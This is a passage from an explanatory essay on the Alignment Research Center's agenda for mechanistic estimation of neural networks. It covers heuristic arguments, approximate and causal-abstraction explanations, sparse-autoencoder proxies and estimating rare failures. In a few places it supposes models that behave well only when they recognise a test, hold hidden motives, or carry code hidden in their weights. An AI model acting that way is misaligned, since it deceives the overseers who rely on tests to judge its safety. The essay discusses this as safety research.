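A commenter on Neyman's post objected that some mathematical facts are simply true, for no deeper reason. For example, the only way to explain why a small computer program stops after exactly 100 steps may be to run it. Hilton replied that the principle allows this. Ten bits are enough to specify any of 1,024 statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle requires a reason only for coincidences too unlikely to come from such a selection. Property P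 was chosen to be that unlikely. Its probability, e^(−2ⁿ), is so small that we wouldn't expect any circuit of reasonable size to have the property by chance.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, mentions a possible counterexample. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it.

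### One-sided arguments

Even valid arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose a hundred unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, and in fact there are fifty of each. With no further information, the best estimate of their sum is zero, which is correct. If someone calculates twenty of the numbers that are 1 and shows us only those, our estimate rises to 20, although every calculation is right.

Christiano and colleagues accept that an unbiased search for arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse by chance, and that someone looking for misleading arguments will usually find them. They hope for an estimator that stays close to the right value once it has been given a good argument, whatever other arguments people add. In the example, we could correct the estimate by calculating the other eighty numbers, but a large network has far too many parts for that. So it matters who looked for the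 arguments and how, for instance when a company explains why its own model is safe. A valid proof doesn't have this problem, since it holds no matter who supplies it or why.

### Structure that nobody has noticed

Christiano and colleagues discuss a case in which overlooked structure reversed a conclusion. If we presume independence, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ should have about three solutions in positive whole numbers up to a million, and infinitely many in total. The estimated probability that a solution exists is therefore 1, but there is none. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. Checking all numbers up to a million would have given only a weak warning, because the estimate gave a 5% chance of finding no solutions.

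Christiano and colleagues think such reversals are rare. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The same kind of heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, though very far apart, and in 1988 Noam Elkies found that solutions do exist. In the smallest, d is 422,481. Christiano and colleagues also looked at a list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because they had no formal standard for what counts as convincing.

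An estimate can also be right about typical behaviour and wrong about rare events. One example is fifteen balls that start in the left half of a frictionless pool table and move in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent, each soon has almost exactly a 50% chance of being in either half, and the small remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time t. Treating them as independent ignores the possibility that all fifteen are moving almost parallel to the dividing line, in which case they may never collide and will stay on the left. The probability of this shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵, so after a long time it accounts for most of the bias. The 50% estimate is still excellent, but the estimated bias is far too small. Someone worried about rare failures in a network needs accurate estimates of such small quantities too.

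ARC's answer is to search for structure so thoroughly that a reversal of the conclusion becomes unlikely. Winer adds that when a heuristic argument fails, there is a more sophisticated one that explains the failure. But Winer's point doesn't help someone who must decide whether to use a model before anyone has found the better argument.

In mathematics, other evidence usually supports a heuristic argument. Gowers's case for π includes the point that a reason for uneven digits would probably have shown up in the first million, and the formula for twin primes agrees with counts. Mathematicians have also had centuries to look for exceptions. Nobody has studied a newly trained network for that long, and tests cannot confirm an estimate for inputs that nobody can sample. Training also adjusts the weights together to produce good results, so unnoticed relations between a network's parts are much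 more likely than unnoticed patterns in π. A heuristic explanation can therefore justify real confidence about π or twin primes, but for a network that confidence would have to come almost entirely from the search for structure.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

ARC wants to automate this search. While a network trains, a second process would build an explanation of it by minimising a score such as total surprise. People would not need to understand the explanation, as long as other programs could use it.

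Matolcsi's main objection is that nobody knows how such a process would decide what needs explaining. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually occurred together in its training data. An explanation of the model has to treat this pattern in the data as a brute fact, because explaining it would require the history of American politics. But if the explanation also treats the model's good behaviour on tests as a brute fact, it can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only to pass the tests.

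The search might also run out of computing power before it reaches anything relevant to safety. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation of these facts might try to rediscover Newton's theory, even though the model doesn't use it. Other behaviour depends on things outside the model, such as websites or the people it talks to, so the weights can't fully explain that behaviour. Matolcsi gives ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of succeeding.

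One reply is that training already leads a network to memorise some facts and derive others without anyone specifying which, so minimising the right score might likewise determine what an explanation should include. However, training only has to produce good performance. The explanation would also have to reveal a hidden motive that doesn't affect performance, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect it either.

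Hilton took the objections seriously but argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works on networks would probably be useful even if the full plan fails. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid the problem of facts learned from data. He expects that problem to become more concrete, and so easier to solve, once researchers have a precise definition of heuristic explanation, though he thinks ARC should work on both the problem and the definition to some extent.

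In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is "very likely to be true". The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50". Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand what they discovered by hand, and he hopes that automatic training could likewise explain what it has produced. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months. ARC has meanwhile turned to the more specific goal of estimating networks' outputs more efficiently than random sampling can (*Competing with sampling*, 2025).

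## When is an approximate explanation accurate enough?

An explanation that people can understand has to leave out most of a large network, so it will get some details wrong. Whether this matters depends on what they want to predict and for which inputs.

### What a simplification can ignore

Physics has a familiar example in the ideal gas law,

pV = nRT,

which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). The law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. For air under ordinary conditions, its predictions are off by less than 0.1%. But if we compress carbon dioxide at 20 °C to about 57 times atmospheric pressure, it becomes almost twice as dense as the law predicts. It then turns into a liquid, which the law doesn't allow for at all.

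In 2008 the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that a good idealisation misdescribes only things that make no difference to what it explains. The size of the molecules makes almost no difference to the pressure in a tyre, so the ideal gas law can ignore it. Size does affect how fast one gas spreads through another, because larger molecules collide more often. Treating molecules as points is therefore accurate enough to explain pressure but not the rate of spreading, even for the same gas under the same conditions.

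Physicists know what the ideal gas law leaves out, so they can expect it to fail when molecules are close together. Researchers who simplify a network often don't know what their simplification leaves out. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the gravity we observe on Earth also explains the Moon's orbit, whereas the regularities found in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings.

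### How errors affect a prediction

Suppose an explanation describes each layer of a network approximately. Each layer adds a new error of at most ε and can multiply the error it receives by at most a. After k layers, the error is

eₖ ≤ a · eₖ₋₁ + ε.

Suppose a model has ten layers, the explanation of each layer is off by at most 0.001, and each layer can double the errors it receives. The total error can then reach 0.001 · (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or about 1.02. If each layer instead shrinks incoming errors to 0.9 of their size, the total stays below 0.007, and even with a thousand layers it would stay below 0.01. The explanation of each layer is equally accurate in both cases, so checking that accuracy one layer at a time is not enough to bound the total error. When errors double, about half of the total comes from the first layer, so that is the best layer to explain more accurately.

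These totals are worst cases, and some of the errors may cancel out. The value of a can also depend on the inputs, so a layer that shrinks errors on ordinary text may double them on computer code.

Whether an error of 1.02 is large depends on the network's scores. A classifier scores each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose an explanation predicts a score of 3.1 for pneumonia and 2.4 for edema, and each prediction is within 0.3 of the true score. At worst the true scores are 2.8 and 2.7, so the network's answer is still pneumonia. If the predictions could be off by 0.4, the true scores might be 2.7 and 2.8, and the answer would be edema. In general, the explanation's top label is guaranteed to match the network's when the gap between its two highest predicted scores is more than twice the error bound. The gap must exceed 2.04 for the explanation with an error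 of 1.02, but only 0.014 for the one with an error of 0.007.

An explanation can therefore be accurate enough for clear cases but useless for borderline ones. Distribution shift can change how many cases are borderline. A shift in scores like the one Chapagai and colleagues found at Stanford can leave more scans near the threshold, where a small error in the explanation is enough to make the answer wrong.

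Researchers often report only how frequently a proxy model gives the same output as the network. If a failure is something we can recognise from the input and output, then

failure rate of the network ≤ failure rate of the proxy + rate of disagreement.

Suppose somebody proves that a proxy never fails, and it matches the network on 99.9% of inputs. The network can then fail only on the 0.1% where the two disagree, but that could still mean a million bad outputs in a billion uses.

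A million tests without a failure would support an upper limit of about 3,000 failures in a billion uses of the network. To support the same limit, the proxy would have to agree with the network on 99.9997% of inputs. Confirming that by sampling would take about a million comparisons without a disagreement. That is as many runs as testing the network directly, although comparing two outputs may take less work than asking a doctor to judge one.

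The same proxy predicts averages very accurately. If it flags 30% of scans, the network flags between 29.9% and 30.1%. Long outputs are harder to predict. If a proxy for a language model picks the same next word 99.9% of the time, and the disagreements are independent, it reproduces a 1,000-word answer exactly only about 37% of the time.

### Approximate causal abstraction

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the network's internal parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a theory of what it means for the two to match. The explanation is a simpler causal model, such as an algorithm, whose variables correspond to parts of the network. The match is exact if, for every change i in a chosen set of changes to the network,

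τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i).

Here τ translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates each change to the network into a change to the algorithm. In an approximate abstraction, changing the network and then translating its state can give a somewhat different result from making the translated change to the algorithm. One can measure this difference by its largest value over all the changes, or by its average over a sample of them.

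Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one. A natural algorithm computes B₁, whether the first two objects are the same, and B₂, whether the last two are, and then checks whether B₁ equals B₂.

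In a small network designed by hand, the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first pair of objects, and two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero if the objects are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. Together these units correspond to B₁.

Researchers test this correspondence with interchange interventions, which replace some of the network's activations on one input with those from another. Suppose the first input is square, square, circle, circle, for which the answer is "yes". The second is square, triangle, circle, circle, for which B₁ is false. We run the network on the first input but overwrite the two units for B₁ with their values from the second. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to "no", because only the last pair now counts as the same.

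Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that at 100% the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network under the swaps performed, but that 100% is uncommon in practice. In earlier work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, they found accuracies around 85% even on inputs from outside the original domain.

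A score of 85% is good evidence that the algorithm captures something about how the network works, but it can't support a claim about rare failures, because the algorithm wrongly predicts the results of 15% of the swaps. The score also covers only swaps, which can combine activations that no ordinary input would produce together, so the algorithm may predict ordinary outputs better or worse than its score suggests.

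A simple explanation with an error may be better than an exact one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Adding this exception to the algorithm would make it match the network perfectly, but they suggest that the simpler version may explain more, partly because simple algorithms may be better guides to new cases. This seems plausible if we want to know how the network usually behaves, but a guarantee about every pair has to account for the exception.

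### Which correspondences should extend to new inputs?

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger showed in earlier work that a network trained on the matching task follows the algorithm, but the match appears only after its activations are rotated, which replaces the values of individual units with weighted sums of them. This raises the question of how complicated the translation between the network and the algorithm should be allowed to be.

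Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any translation is allowed, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that

- there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every output can be produced from some state of each layer;
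- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

In experiments, they even matched an algorithm to networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. When the translation was itself a trained network with eight layers, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so the translation must have supplied the structure the algorithm needs. Linear translations, which use just weighted sums, came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-weight model had been fully trained.

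Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on new examples of the same kind as those they used to fit the translation, but this did not expose the problem. They also note that their theorem does not guarantee that a translation will work on unseen inputs.

Geiger and colleagues accept that an elaborate translation counts as a match, because it lets people control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every match makes a good explanation. They think it would be hard to ask for more than such a match if we only cared about a fixed list of inputs. Usually, though, we have seen a small sample of behaviour and want to predict other cases.

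Suppose a child has done the matching task with shapes and faces, and we think she uses the algorithm. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we expect her to do the task with arrows too. She can do so only if her own way of processing arrows sets B₂ correctly. Similarly, a network has to convert a new kind of input into the right internal values without help from the researchers. There is reason to think it will store new inputs in the same way as old ones if the translation follows its own way of storing information, but little reason if researchers fitted an elaborate translation to the examples they happened to have.

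Linear translations are a plausible choice because later parts of a network can easily compute weighted sums. But they may be too restrictive, since some small networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear translation captures. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but they expect the right restrictions to depend on the kind of system and how it learns.

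Their argument is a good reason to distrust elaborate translations, but simple ones can also fail on new inputs. In the English-to-Spanish example, the explanation concerned a single neuron and needed no translation, yet "detects doctors" and "detects men" fitted that neuron equally well.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether proxies stay faithful when inputs change. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket. The networks had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. In training, brackets were nested at most ten deep.

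The networks were perfectly accurate on bracket arrangements seen in training, even when the bracket types differed, and almost perfectly accurate on new arrangements. Their accuracy was about 75% when brackets were nested more deeply than in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer in three ways. One proxy kept only the few directions in which the head's activations varied most across 1,000 training sequences. Another sorted the activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. The third made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position.

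With only four of the 32 dimensions, the first proxy gave nearly the same predictions as the network on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it made many errors that the network didn't make, so it underestimated how well the network would generalise. The clustering proxy also matched the network less closely on new arrangements. The third proxy was faithful on both familiar and new arrangements, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the network. This kind of error is more dangerous, because someone who relied on the proxy would expect too few failures.

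The activations help explain the first proxy's errors. They varied most with whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and less with its exact depth. The simplified head therefore often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even may be enough to find the right bracket in a simple arrangement, but more complicated arrangements require the exact depth.

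Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly. The simplified networks matched the originals more closely on Java than on the other languages. The largest gaps came from an attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. When they simplified only this head, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

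There was no discernible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help to predict a bracket. The gaps were smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby characters. These experiments used small networks and simplified one component at a time, so they don't show how large the gaps would be in a modern language model. But they show that a simplified model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still make large errors on others.

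### Later tests with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now simplify networks with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activation from them. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes how replacing the original model's activation with this reconstruction creates a proxy model.

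An autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment with artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of the four types of autoencoder failed to find them even in the easiest setting, despite reconstructing the data well. One of these found only 3 of 3,200 features, while the fourth type found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, the best type found 43% and the rest found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

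This bias towards common features can make predictions about new inputs less reliable. A feature that is rare in training adds little to the average reconstruction error, so an autoencoder can miss it and still have a low error. If that feature is common in later inputs, the proxy will be wrong much more often. Friedman and colleagues had suggested a similar reason for the gaps they found: simplifications may keep only the most strongly represented features.

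*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) likewise concludes that training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its features behave outside the training distribution. In one of its tests on photographs, a simple classifier using the original activations had an F1 score of 0.998 (1 is perfect), while the best combinations of features from two types of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The methods had different access to labels, so the comparison was not entirely fair, but it suggests that the features lost information that was easy to read from the activations.

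*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used autoencoders to steer an image model, which means changing its activations to improve its answers. For a collection of bird photographs, the autoencoder's reconstructions were worse than using the average activation every time, and steering reduced accuracy by 2.95% in one test and 5.84% in another. With autoencoders trained on the kind of images being classified, steering improved accuracy on all six collections. The experiment tested steering rather than prediction, but it shows that the same method can help or harm depending on how well the autoencoder fits the inputs.

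Some autoencoders work better than others on new inputs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that one type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, reconstructed out-of-distribution images well. Reconstruction therefore doesn't have to be worse on new inputs, but a low error on familiar data isn't enough to show that it won't be.

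### Several explanations of one network

Different explanations can also fit the same network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in this network that each gave the right answer on every test input. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR. They also searched the network for places that matched either of two algorithms for XOR, and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

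As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

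If several explanations agree on every input of interest, as with Hadad and colleagues' two circuits for x₂, it doesn't matter for prediction which one we choose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results.

The choice does matter if the explanations agree only on the inputs tested. For example, the formulas

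|x₁ − x₂| and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

both compute XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1. But if both inputs are 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Someone who had tested the network only on 0s and 1s would have no basis for choosing between them.

Running the network on inputs where the explanations disagree can rule out some of those explanations, but the ones that remain may still share a mistake.

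Another option is to rely only on what different explanations have in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model find different individual features, but that the subspaces these features occupy (sets of directions among the activations) are reproducible. It also cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A prediction that depends only on the algorithm is therefore safer than one that depends on a particular feature. However, agreement between explanations fitted to the same data is weak evidence about other data, because they may all have missed features that were too rare in the data they shared.

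### How much accuracy a question needs

How accurate an approximation must be depends on the question. The table gives sufficient conditions for using a proxy to answer four questions about an X-ray network.

| Question about the network | Sufficient condition on the proxy |
|---|---|
| What share of new scans will it flag, to within one percentage point? | It agrees with the network on at least 99% of new scans. |
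| Which label will it give this scan? | Its error in each score is less than half the gap between its two highest scores for this scan. |
| Will it fail at most 3,000 times in a billion uses? | It never fails, and it disagrees with the network on at most three in a million inputs in use. |
| Will it give a wrong label to any scan in a set X? | It labels every scan in X correctly, and its score errors are less than half the gap for all of them. |

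A few hundred comparisons on a random sample of new scans are enough to show 99% agreement, provided they find no disagreements. A claim about every scan in X needs a proof, like those Hadad and colleagues obtained for circuits in small regions.

All four conditions concern the inputs on which people will use the network. Agreement measured on other inputs helps only if we also assume something about how the two sets of inputs differ. For example, if no input is more than a hundred times as common in use as in testing, a disagreement rate of 0.1% in testing could rise to at most 10% in use.

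Researchers can test fidelity on many more kinds of input than they can test correctness, because comparing two outputs doesn't require knowing the right answer. They can invent inputs, as Friedman and colleagues did with deeply nested brackets, or use data from several sources. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained autoencoders on different datasets and measured how well each one reconstructed a language model's activations on the other datasets. Researchers can also search for inputs on which a proxy and its network disagree.

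Anyone who has the new inputs can run the network on them, so an approximation is most useful for inputs that nobody has yet. Its fidelity on those inputs has to be argued from how the network works. The best starting point is knowing what the approximation leaves out, as it is with the gas law. Someone who knew that the four-dimensional proxy kept little more than whether a depth was odd or even could have predicted, without testing, that it would fail on arrangements where the exact depth mattered.

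## Can an explanation estimate failures too rare to show up in tests?

Knowing what a simplification leaves out can help people predict which inputs the simplification will get wrong, but not how often the model itself will fail. If a model will be used a billion times and a single failure would be a disaster, its developers need to estimate failure rates far too low for ordinary testing to measure.

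### Why sampling fails

Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a failure, so the estimated failure rate will almost always be zero, just as it would be if the true rate were 10⁻²⁰. By the 3/n rule, a million tests without a failure show only that the rate is below about three in a million. To measure the rate to within about 10%, testers would have to observe around a hundred failures, which would take about 100 billion tests.

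When the failure rate p is below 1/N, estimating it from N tests gives a larger expected squared error than always guessing zero. The expected squared error is p² for the guess and about p/N for the measured rate.

ARC gives an example of how much a known structure could help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the rate of catastrophes is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million tests are enough to estimate it roughly. But this estimate depends on independence. If one in a thousand of the inputs that meet the first condition also meet the other two, the rate is 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher, and a few million tests would almost certainly not reveal the difference. The reason to believe the conditions are independent therefore has to come from understanding the model.

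### The matching sampling principle

ARC's goal of beating random sampling depends on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any architecture (a network's design, without its weights), some mechanistic estimate of the average output is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Researchers derive a mechanistic estimate from the weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The principle also covers failure rates, since a failure rate is the average of an output that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

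Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, each architecture has an estimation method G such that, for a network with weights θ and a suitable explanation π,

(G(θ, π, ε) − true average)² ≤ ε² · variance,

and G takes no longer than those 1/ε² runs, up to a constant factor. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights.

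This first version has a loophole, because π could contain the true average. ARC closes it by splitting each input into two parts, c and x, and asking for the average over x with c fixed at a random value. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such averages, far too many to list in π.

The principle comes in three versions.

| Version | Networks it covers | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Networks with random weights, on average | None, in the cases solved so far |
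| Trained-network | Networks from a given training procedure, on average over its random choices | A second program builds it during training, in a similar amount of time |
| Worst-case | Any weights, even ones an adversary picked | A short one exists, but perhaps nobody can find it |

The trained-network version would be the most useful for safety and would roughly double the computation needed for training. Its second program monitors the whole training run, partly because someone could hide code in the finished weights that nobody could find by reading them. ARC does not require G to check that the explanation is correct. The promised accuracy is an average over training runs, so the estimate for one network could be far off without anyone noticing.

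An example shows why someone might believe this. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns TRUE for 49% of inputs, when a simple argument would lead us to expect 50%. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, that gap is far too large to be chance, so by the no-coincidence principle there is a reason for it. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter. Someone who knows this can run the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings of those bits and get the exact share, whereas 1,024 random samples would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. If there is only time for 512 runs, knowing the structure helps much less, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure.

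The conjecture is bold, as its proponents admit. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of each program's strategy, without having them play.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but two formulas for Winer's example of numbers with an even count of prime factors make the idea fairly precise. Let λ(i) be 1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The aim is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰. Both methods calculate λ for m of these numbers and add up the results:

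sampling estimate = (1/m) · Σ λ(i)

mechanistic estimate = (1/2³⁰) · Σ λ(i)

Dividing by m treats the checked numbers as representative of the rest, while dividing by 2³⁰ counts every unchecked number as 0, midway between 1 and −1.

The m numbers can be chosen at random, as long as they don't change the estimate for the other numbers. The same rule applies inside a network. If two neurons both have high activations on 100 inputs, researchers can't assume the same for other inputs unless they find the reason in the weights.

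This strictness is useful if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, because a million clean tests would then be evidence only about those million inputs. The drawback is that the starting assumptions may be badly wrong. In Winer's example, mathematicians have proved that about half of all numbers have an even count, but not that different numbers are independent. A mechanistic estimate also has no known margin of error until somebody proves one or compares the estimate with brute force, whereas sampling has one that doesn't depend on such assumptions.

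### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success is with networks that have n units in each layer and independent random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one such network from its weights, without running it. Each input consists of n independent numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

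The algorithm passes summary statistics from layer to layer. It starts with the means, variances and correlations of the inputs, which are known exactly. Each layer first forms weighted sums, whose statistics follow exactly from those of the previous layer. It then replaces every negative sum with zero, and the statistics after this step have to be approximated. The simplest reasonable approximation is to assume that the sums are normally distributed and calculate their means and covariances after the negative ones are set to zero.

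A network with two inputs shows where errors come from:

h₁ = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), h₂ = max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂), y = max(0, h₁ − h₂).

The two sums inside h₁ and h₂ each have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and they are uncorrelated. After the cut-off, h₁ and h₂ each have a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.68. Treating this difference as normally distributed gives an estimate of about 0.33 for the average of y, but the true average is 0.28. The estimate is too high because h₁ and h₂ are both zero for a quarter of all inputs, so their difference has a spike at zero that a normal distribution lacks.

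In a wide network, each sum has hundreds of terms instead of two, so its distribution is much closer to normal. To reduce the error further, the algorithm can also track higher-order cumulants, which extend variance and covariance to three or more values at a time. These are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from normal. With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

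Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth that use polynomial functions instead of the cut-off, and it requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm with the usual cut-off on networks 256 units wide.

| Hidden layers | Result against sampling with the same number of operations |
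|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

In actual running time the algorithm is often slower than sampling, since nobody has seriously optimised the code.

The researchers also estimated the probability that a unit's value after several layers exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the relative error was under 30% even for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, a hundred times lower than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 1 in 57 million.

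These networks are untrained, so they don't do anything useful. The method works because independent random weights keep the activations close to normally distributed. Training adjusts the weights together, which can create relations that low-order statistics miss. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₃ = x₁ · x₂. Any two of the three are independent, yet all three equal 1 in a quarter of cases, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent. If a failure occurs when all three are 1, an algorithm that tracked only pairs would estimate its probability at half the true value.

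*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would need an explanation that identifies which higher-order relations to track, and a way to update that explanation after each training step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder and does not yet have it.

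### Small trained networks

For trained networks, the evidence so far is discouraging. *AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, which they read one number at a time.

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Error rate | State of the explanation |
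|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 1.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 4.7% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The smallest network picks it using the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, the difference between a₀ and a₁ can't cause an error. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are nearly the same. The share of inputs in that narrow range gives an error rate of 1 in 2π · 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for an estimate this good.

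Checking one region at a time soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and did roughly as well as sampling. For the network with 432 weights, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do. One stores approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest. ARC used what it had learned to design by hand a larger network that is right 99% of the time.

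But the other 11 units have denser connections, and nobody has dealt with the way the approximation errors accumulate. So the researchers understand part of how the network works but still can't calculate its accuracy as well as sampling can. Ten thousand random runs measure that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC would regard matching sampling here as "a major research breakthrough". The network's failure rate is 4.7%, which isn't rare. A method that can't yet estimate such common failures in a network with 432 weights is a very long way from estimating one-in-a-billion failures in a language model.

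In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) used mechanistic estimates of accuracy to train small recurrent networks. Ordinary training can't target accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the answers on a sample. The mechanistic estimates do change when the weights change slightly, and training on them often gave higher accuracy than training on the standard loss.

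### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest to improve on its algorithms, using networks with random weights much like those in the experiments above. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, allows any method, including sampling, although the organisers expect the best methods to avoid sampling entirely. According to AIcrowd's *problem setup*, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum share of a tenth.

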